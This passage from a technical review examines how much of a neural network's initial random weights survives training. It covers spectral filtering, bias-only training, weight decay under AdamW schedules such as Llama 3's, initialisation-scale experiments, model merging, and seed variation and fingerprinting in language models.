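Resets remove a layer's whole update, whereas spectral filtering sets only some of the trained matrix's singular values to zero. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) applied this filtering to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, removing the smallest singular values first. In one convolutional layer, about 90 per cent of the singular values could be removed before training accuracy fell sharply. When the same network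 had learned completely random labels, accuracy fell sharply after about 30 per cent were removed. The general rule was in the largest singular values, while the memorised labels also needed intermediate ones, whose singular vectors looked random.

In networks trained with some wrong labels, filtering even raised test accuracy by up to 6 per cent. The filtering removed small singular values and corrected the large ones for the shift caused by the bulk. It did not help after very long overfitting, by which point signal and noise had apparently mixed. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) also reports removing singular values below the Marchenko–Pastur edge without losing accuracy.

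Large language models are more sensitive to the removal of parts of a weight matrix's spectrum. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, zeroed all the outliers in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 81.4 to 25.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In LLaMA-2-7B, they instead removed as many values from the bulk as there were outliers. HellaSwag accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 71.0 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 45.8 to 32.9 per cent.

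The comparison is uneven because it uses different models and the outliers are much larger than the bulk values. In Mistral's query matrices, outliers make up over a third of the singular values and 87.5 per cent of the total squared size, so removing them leaves little of the matrix. Still, removing 7,013 bulk singular values from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices alone cut its MMLU score from 66.0 to 25.4 per cent, again about chance. The bulk of a trained language model must therefore contain learned structure, which is expected if many updates are individually too weak to produce an outlier. Staats and colleagues also found learned structure below the band. Removing the smallest singular values did much more damage after fine-tuning than before it.

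Zeroing the bulk is also different from removing W_0, because it keeps some of W_0 in the outliers and discards some of the update. The update of strength 2, for example, produces an outlier at 2.5. W_0 contributes 1.0 of that 2.5, and the outlier's singular vectors mix the update's directions with random ones.

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, avoid part of this problem by removing pieces of the update and leaving the starting weights in place. They trained a fully connected network on robot control, a ResNet-18 on images and a GPT-2 on text, each on four tasks in turn. After each task, they deleted from the update every component whose input or output direction belonged to an outlier. As a control, they repeated the deletion with an equal number of randomly chosen bulk directions.

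On the first task, which started from random weights, deleting the outlier part did at least ten times as much damage, partly because it removes a larger change. When both deletions were scaled to the same size, the outlier part still mattered more in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task. In these networks, performance on each task depended mostly on the updates along a small set of directions.

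An outlier is not always useful, however. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer network whose targets depend on only a few directions of the input. Each training step adds a multiple of the whole input to a neuron's weights, including coordinates irrelevant to the target. In a simulation with 1,000 ReLU neurons and one relevant direction, the largest squared singular value of the part of the weights at right angles to that direction grew to about 63, while the initial bulk ended at 4. The network generalised better if these irrelevant components kept their initial directions.

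A useful signal does not always produce a lasting outlier. In the linear model of *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026), the outlier due to the true signal may never appear, appear and persist, or exist for only part of training.

### Training only the biases

A network can also learn without changing its weights at all. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, fix all the weights of a two-layer network at their random initial values and train only the bias b_r of each hidden neuron. With g_r(x) for the gate of neuron r, and leaving out constants, the output is

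f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r g_r(x) (w_{r,0} · x) + (1/√m) Σ_r a_r g_r(x) b_r.

This is a fixed-gate split in which ΔW is zero because only the biases are trained. The part of the output that comes from the initial weights can still change, because changing a bias can open or close a gate.

A gradient step on one example changes the bias of every neuron whose gate is open by the same amount, up to the sign a_r. The neural tangent kernel between two inputs is therefore proportional to the fraction of neurons whose gates are open at both. Two inputs with the same open gates receive exactly the same correction, however far apart they are. The initial weights and the biases determine which inputs share open gates. As long as no gate flips, training is ordinary least squares with the gates as features.

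Chaudhari and Moura trained such networks on 30 points in five dimensions with a smooth target. At a width of 256, 32 gates (12.5 per cent) flipped at a typical training input, and the final loss was about 0.006. At a width of 16,384, more gates flipped, 231, but they made up only 1.4 per cent of the total, and the loss was about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The wider network's test predictions were also closer to those of least squares with the initial gates. The difference fell from 17 to 1.5 per cent of the change that least squares predicts.

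Training does not change the spectrum of the weight matrices in these networks, so looking for outliers in the spectrum would reveal no sign of learning. The networks still need their initial weights, because without the input weights each neuron would output a constant and the network would give the same answer to every input.

### Why deleting W_0 is not a clean test

Subtracting W_0 from the trained weights and running the network on ΔW alone does not reliably test whether ΔW accounts for most of what the network has learned about the task. The early example with 10,000 neurons shows why. One training step lowered the output at x by 1 by moving each of the 5,000 open neurons by 0.02. The half with a_r = −1 moved in the direction of x, and the other half moved in the opposite direction.

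Without W_0, only these tiny movements remain, and they determine the gates. At x, the neurons that moved against x are now off, and the remaining 2,500 lower the output by only 0.5, half of the true change. At −x, the neurons that moved against x switch on and raise the output by 0.5. In the real network, the step had no effect at −x because every neuron that moved was off there.

Deleting W_0 from a deeper network also changes both the size of the activations and the features that later layers have adapted to. A collapse in accuracy would not show how much W_0 contributed to the task-specific computation, because accuracy also collapses in a network where only the biases were trained and the weights are still random. W_0 could still have mattered if accuracy stayed high, because it affected every gradient that went into ΔW.

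Replacing W_0 after training can do far more damage than replacing it before. Jesus and colleagues' wide networks reached about the same loss from different random draws, whether or not the initial weights contained the shape of a letter. But when Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced a single layer of a trained plain network with another random draw, its accuracy fell to chance.

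## How long do the initial weights last under practical training recipes?

Plain gradient descent and Adam only add updates to W_0, so all of it is still present in the trained weights, however small its share. Large networks usually train with weight decay as well. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

W_t = (1 − η_t λ) W_{t−1} − η_t u_t.

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, λ is the strength of the decay and u_t is Adam's rescaled gradient. The decay is "decoupled" because Adam's rescaling doesn't touch it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, apply the formula from the first step to the last and get

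The weights after T training steps are W_T = s_0 W_0 − Σ_t s_t η_t u_t, where s_t is the product of (1 − η_i λ) over all steps i after t.

The surviving fraction of the initial weights is s_0, the product of the decay factors over all training steps. An update made at step t decays only during later steps, so recent updates keep more of their size than old ones.

With weight decay, W_0 and ΔW still add up to the trained weights, but ΔW includes −(1 − s_0)W_0, the part of the initial weights that decay has removed. If every gradient were zero, long training would produce a ΔW close to −W_0 even though the network had learned nothing. It is therefore better to compare s_0W_0, the part of the initial weights that remains, with the sum of the decayed updates.

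When ηλ is small, s_0 is close to exp(−λ Σ η_t). With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.003 per cent. The surviving fraction of W_0 is about 0.74 after 10,000 steps, 0.05 after 100,000 and 10⁻¹³ after a million. That last fraction is far below the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which is roughly one part in ten million.

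Wang and Aitchison's *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. In this example, the timescale is about 33,000 steps.

### Real schedules

Learning rates usually rise during a short warm-up and then fall for the rest of training. Their order doesn't matter for W_0, because s_0 depends only on their total, but it does affect how much each update contributes to the final weights. As *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out, that contribution depends on both the learning rate at the time of the update and the rest of the schedule, which determines how much of the update survives.

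Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, is a realistic example. Its published learning rate schedule peaks at 0.00008 and then follows a cosine curve down to almost zero over 1.2 million steps, so the average is about 0.00004. Bordt and colleagues assume a weight decay of 0.1. The exponent is then 0.1 × 0.00004 × 1,200,000 = 4.8, so about 0.8 per cent of W_0 remains. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak, about 0.007 per cent would have remained.

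Bordt and colleagues plotted these fractions for three models. By the end of training, the updates from the first 10 per cent of Llama 3 405B's run and the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's had almost vanished from the weights. In a model with 124 million weights, a clearly nonzero fraction of even the initial weights remained. Whether a recipe erases W_0 therefore depends on its length and learning rate, and a short run with standard settings may not erase it.

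Even 0.8 per cent is easy to detect. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix ends training at about its original Frobenius norm, its correlation with its initial values would be about 0.008, while two unrelated matrices of this size typically correlate by only 0.00024. Anyone who had kept the initial values could detect them in the trained matrix, although they would contribute very little to the layer's output.

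### Influence without a surviving term

Since the early updates were computed from W_0, it can affect the result long after its own term has vanished.

The sign of an initial weight can permanently determine the sign of the trained weight, even after weight decay has removed almost all of the initial weight's direct contribution. One example is a model with a single weight w, output w², target 1, loss ¼(w² − 1)² and weight decay 0.1. Gradient descent from w = 0.1 ends at 0.95, and from w = −0.1 it ends at −0.95. After a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, the initial weight's direct contribution has shrunk to a magnitude of only 10⁻¹⁴. The output is 0.9 in both cases, so the initial sign has no effect on the trained function here.

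In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of sensitivity in real networks. They copied a network at some point in training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies settle in separate low-loss regions, as shown by a rise in loss along the straight line between their final weights. The same change made later had no such effect. Wider networks and longer warm-up made training more stable, but did not remove the sensitivity near initialisation.

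The surviving fraction can also overstate an earlier update's influence, because later updates may cancel that update before decay removes it. Bordt and colleagues put benchmark questions into a language model's training data, some of them 144 times, and measured how much better the model did on them than on unseen questions. They then continued training on other text with four strengths of weight decay. In every case the advantage faded faster than s_t, and it also faded without any weight decay. These tests measure memory of training examples, so they don't establish that s_0 is an upper limit on the influence of W_0, and the one-weight model shows that it isn't always one.

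### Layers followed by normalisation

Many layers feed into a normalisation layer, which rescales their outputs to a standard size. Doubling all the weights in the preceding layer therefore leaves the normalised output unchanged. That layer's function depends only on the direction of its weight matrix, and so on the ratio between s_0W_0 and the accumulated updates.

Weight decay alone does not remove W_0's contribution to a normalised output. If the gradients were zero, W_0 could shrink to a thousandth of its size and the output would stay the same, apart from the effect of the small constant that normalisers add to avoid dividing by zero. Decay reduces W_0's relative contribution during training because new updates are added at full size after W_0 and the old updates have shrunk.

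W_0's share can also fall without weight decay. Since rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to the current weights, so each plain gradient step makes them longer. If every update is 1 per cent as long as W_0 and points in a random direction perpendicular to the current weights, the squared length doubles after 10,000 updates, and W_0 accounts for half of it. After a million updates, W_0 accounts for about 1 per cent.

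With weight decay, the length of the weights instead settles where growth and shrinkage balance. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) calculates that each step of gradient descent then changes the weights by √(2ηλ) of their length, which is 0.8 per cent for the value of ηλ used above. Once the length is constant, s_0 tracks W_0's share directly, provided the updates are unrelated to W_0.

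In a normalised layer trained with plain gradient descent, larger weights produce smaller gradients, and each step is also smaller relative to the weights it changes. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) reviews work that describes this with an effective learning rate of η/‖W‖², so a layer that starts with weights 25 times as large initially changes direction 625 times more slowly. With Adam the factor is only 25, because Adam's step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

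The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the norm of its weights still affects the network's output. In the experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalised layers much more than the output layer. The surviving fraction s_0 of the initial weights is the same for every layer with the same settings, but in the output layer the loss gradient can increase the weight norm again.

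### Does the initial scale still matter after training?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how the size of the initial weights affects networks trained with different recipes. They trained ResNet-9, a small residual network with batch normalisation, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The initial weights had a standard deviation of σ_w/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, and σ_w took 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. Combined with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, these values gave 6,250 networks.

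All of them started with a learning rate of 0.001, which fell along a cosine curve over 300 epochs (passes through the data). For each network, Das and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each σ_w and measured "initialisation memory" as the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

At a batch size of 128, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each gradient from one batch) reached 85.0 per cent test accuracy from the smallest initial weights and 58.6 per cent from the largest. The spread was 26.5 points, even though training accuracy was at least 99.5 per cent at every scale. With other optimisers, the spread was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer method. At a batch size of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for plain SGD, 10.9 for SGD with momentum and 1.6 for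 Adam.

Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged, although this control used one seed. A higher learning rate reduced the spread, and combining it with an L2 penalty (a loss term proportional to the squared weights, which for plain SGD acts like weight decay) reduced it far more. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the spread fell to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

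Das and colleagues also tried a well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly shifted and flipped images. At a batch size of 128, accuracy was 94.2 per cent from both the smallest and the largest initial weights. They tested only these two extremes. At a batch size of 16, the same recipe was unstable for some seeds.

At the low learning rate, data augmentation and a different normalisation reduced the dependence but did not remove it. At a batch size of 128, randomly shifting and flipping the images cut SGD's spread to 18.9 points, and replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation as well cut it to 15.2. Deeper networks had slightly smaller spreads, 24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 for ResNet-110, mainly because they no longer fitted even the training data when they started from large weights.

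Weight decay can't explain why AdamW did so well. With a decay of 0.0001 and an average learning rate of about 0.0005, it leaves 99.5 per cent of W_0 in place after 94,000 steps. Adam did about as well with no weight decay. In both, the updates outgrew the initial weights. A weight in a neuron with 1,000 inputs starts at a typical size of 0.08 when σ_w is 2.5. If Adam moves it by 0.001 per step with random signs, it typically ends up about 0.14 from its starting value after 20,000 steps, which is roughly when AdamW reached its best checkpoint from this initialisation scale.

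Batch normalisation may also help explain the difference between optimisers. In a network that uses it, the scale of most initial weights doesn't affect the initial function, but it affects how fast training changes their direction. σ_w varies by a factor of 25, so SGD's effective learning rate varies by a factor of 625. Training times are consistent with this. At a batch size of 128, SGD took 11 epochs to reach 99.5 per cent training accuracy from the smallest weights and 79 from the largest, while Adam took 17 and 15. Part of the "memory" may therefore come from training with too small an effective step. The output layer may also contribute, since it is not normalised and large weights there make the initial function large.

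### Three forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues propose that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. They suggest three sums over the training steps instead, each for a different way of forgetting:

- SGD noise and finite steps: (1/b) Σ η_t², where b is the batch size
- L2 penalty or weight decay: λ Σ η_t
- Adaptive optimisers such as Adam: Σ η_t

The second clock is the exponent in the surviving fraction. The reasoning behind all three comes from a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. Under continuous gradient descent, a² − b² stays constant, as does a_r² − ‖w_r‖² in a two-layer ReLU network. With a target of 1, training takes the weights from (1, 0) to (1.27, 0.79), and from (2, 0) to (2.06, 0.49). Both final pairs multiply to 1, but they still depend on the starting weights.

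An L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights like exp(−2λt), over a timescale of 1/(2λ). Without a penalty, each SGD step changes this difference only by an amount proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, because the terms proportional to η cancel. The part of the change due to batch noise is also inversely proportional to the batch size b. Adam rescales the gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights separately, so the terms no longer cancel and the difference changes in proportion to η. At a learning rate of 0.001, η² is a thousand times smaller than η, which is why the initial difference fades so slowly under SGD.

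For plain SGD without a penalty, the accuracy spreads follow the first clock well. The clock values below don't account for the decrease in learning rate within each 300-epoch run, and neither do Das and colleagues' own estimates.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.01 | about 26 |
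| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The spread drops sharply only once the clock exceeds 1. The networks in the last row fitted only 91 per cent of their training data, so their spread is harder to interpret. A similar check supports the second clock. At a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 gives the same clock value, 0.94, as a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01, and the spreads were similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising the clock to 4.7 brought the spread below 1 point.

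Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about deep networks. The three sums have no common unit, so a value of 1 can mean a different amount of forgetting for each.

Their measure is also much narrower than the share of the output that comes from W_0. It averages over seeds and measures only whether accuracy depends on the initial scale. Two networks from different random draws could disagree on many images and still have the same accuracy, and the measure would be zero. Das and colleagues conclude that initialisation should leave no persistent fingerprint under modern recipes with strong regularisation. Their experiments support this for the effect of scale on accuracy, but they didn't test whether the trained network still depends on the particular random draw.

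### Adding two trained networks together

Model merging offers a different test of whether weight decay removes the initial weights' response. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) trained two networks on different tasks, whose inputs were orthogonal to each other, and added their weight matrices. Without weight decay, each network's first layer would keep its random initial response to the other task's inputs, and the merged network would include that response.

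Weight decay shrinks this response at a known rate. For a two-layer ReLU network trained with plain gradient descent and an L2 penalty, and an input z at right angles to all the training inputs,

W_t z = (1 − ηλ)^t W_0 z.

In the main experiments, the learning rate was 1, λ was 0.0001 and training took 100,000 steps, so 0.005 per cent of the initial response remained. The merged networks, which had two hidden layers, reached a low loss on both tasks. With weaker decay, the merged network did much worse than the separate ones. The merged network also did badly if both separate networks had been trained on the same kind of inputs with different labels, because their learned responses then interfered.

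The result is good evidence that decay removes the direct response of W_0 in these directions. The proof is less useful for inputs that are only nearly orthogonal, because the bound gains a term of up to ε/λ, where ε is the largest inner product between the two tasks' inputs. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, this is 100, which is too large to guarantee anything about a network whose outputs are of order 1.

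Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also connect decay with low rank. If training with an L2 penalty reaches a point where the weights stop changing, decay and gradient must cancel, so

λW = −∇L(W).

Every weight matrix is then a multiple of the loss gradient, with no separate W_0 term. In a deep linear network, all the hidden matrices have rank one. In small ReLU networks, stronger decay lowered the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, which is 1 for a matrix of rank one. This happened even when the networks misclassified many examples, so low rank does not show that a network has learned successfully.

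They report that this ratio is also far below the matrix dimension in pretrained language models such as GPT-J. That comparison provides little information about W_0, because even a purely random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a ratio of only 32.

### Seeds in language-model pretraining

Researchers can also draw new initial weights and see how the trained model changes. In most language-model studies, however, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the two separately for a model with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

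If the two effects were independent and added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which would make sense if either change alone is enough to make training follow a different path, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. But each figure comes from only five runs, so the estimates are rough.

Benchmark scores can vary more than the loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied substantially, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag scores and how well the models predicted Wikipedia text were fairly stable. Averaging over tasks hides much of the variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion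 weights had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5.

Training also follows a similar course from different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and found highly consistent training dynamics with a few outlier runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared three seeds after 10 billion tokens and found nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers in each.

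The models' predictions agree less steadily. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between two models trained from different random seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The predictions began nearly uniform, quickly converged, then diverged sharply and slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

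Models with different seeds can therefore perform alike and still be distinguishable. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could identify which model had written a text even when the models differed only in their seed. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) use the weights instead, and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. But related pairs include a fine-tuned model and its original, which share trained weights as well as initial ones, so this result alone doesn't show that W_0 survives a long pretraining run.

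The most direct evidence of a lasting trace comes from *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which found that untrained Transformers strongly prefer certain next tokens when given random token sequences. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens ranked the same token first for 6 per cent of long sequences when initialised with one seed, and a different token first for 10 per cent when initialised with another. In small LLaMA-style models the preference was far weaker, at under 0.1 per cent.

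Li and colleagues then trained a model on a large collection of web text and compared its last hidden layer with that of its untrained version, again on random sequences. For the 50 dimensions with the strongest initial bias, the correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model trained from a different seed, but on average they were consistently higher. A statistical test based on such correlations could identify which models shared an initialisation.

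The trace of the initialisation could be much weaker on ordinary text than on random token sequences. Random sequences are very unlike the training text, and in lazy networks the initial function survives best far from the training data. The correlations could come from a remnant of W_0 or from early updates computed from W_0, so they don't establish how the trace lasted.
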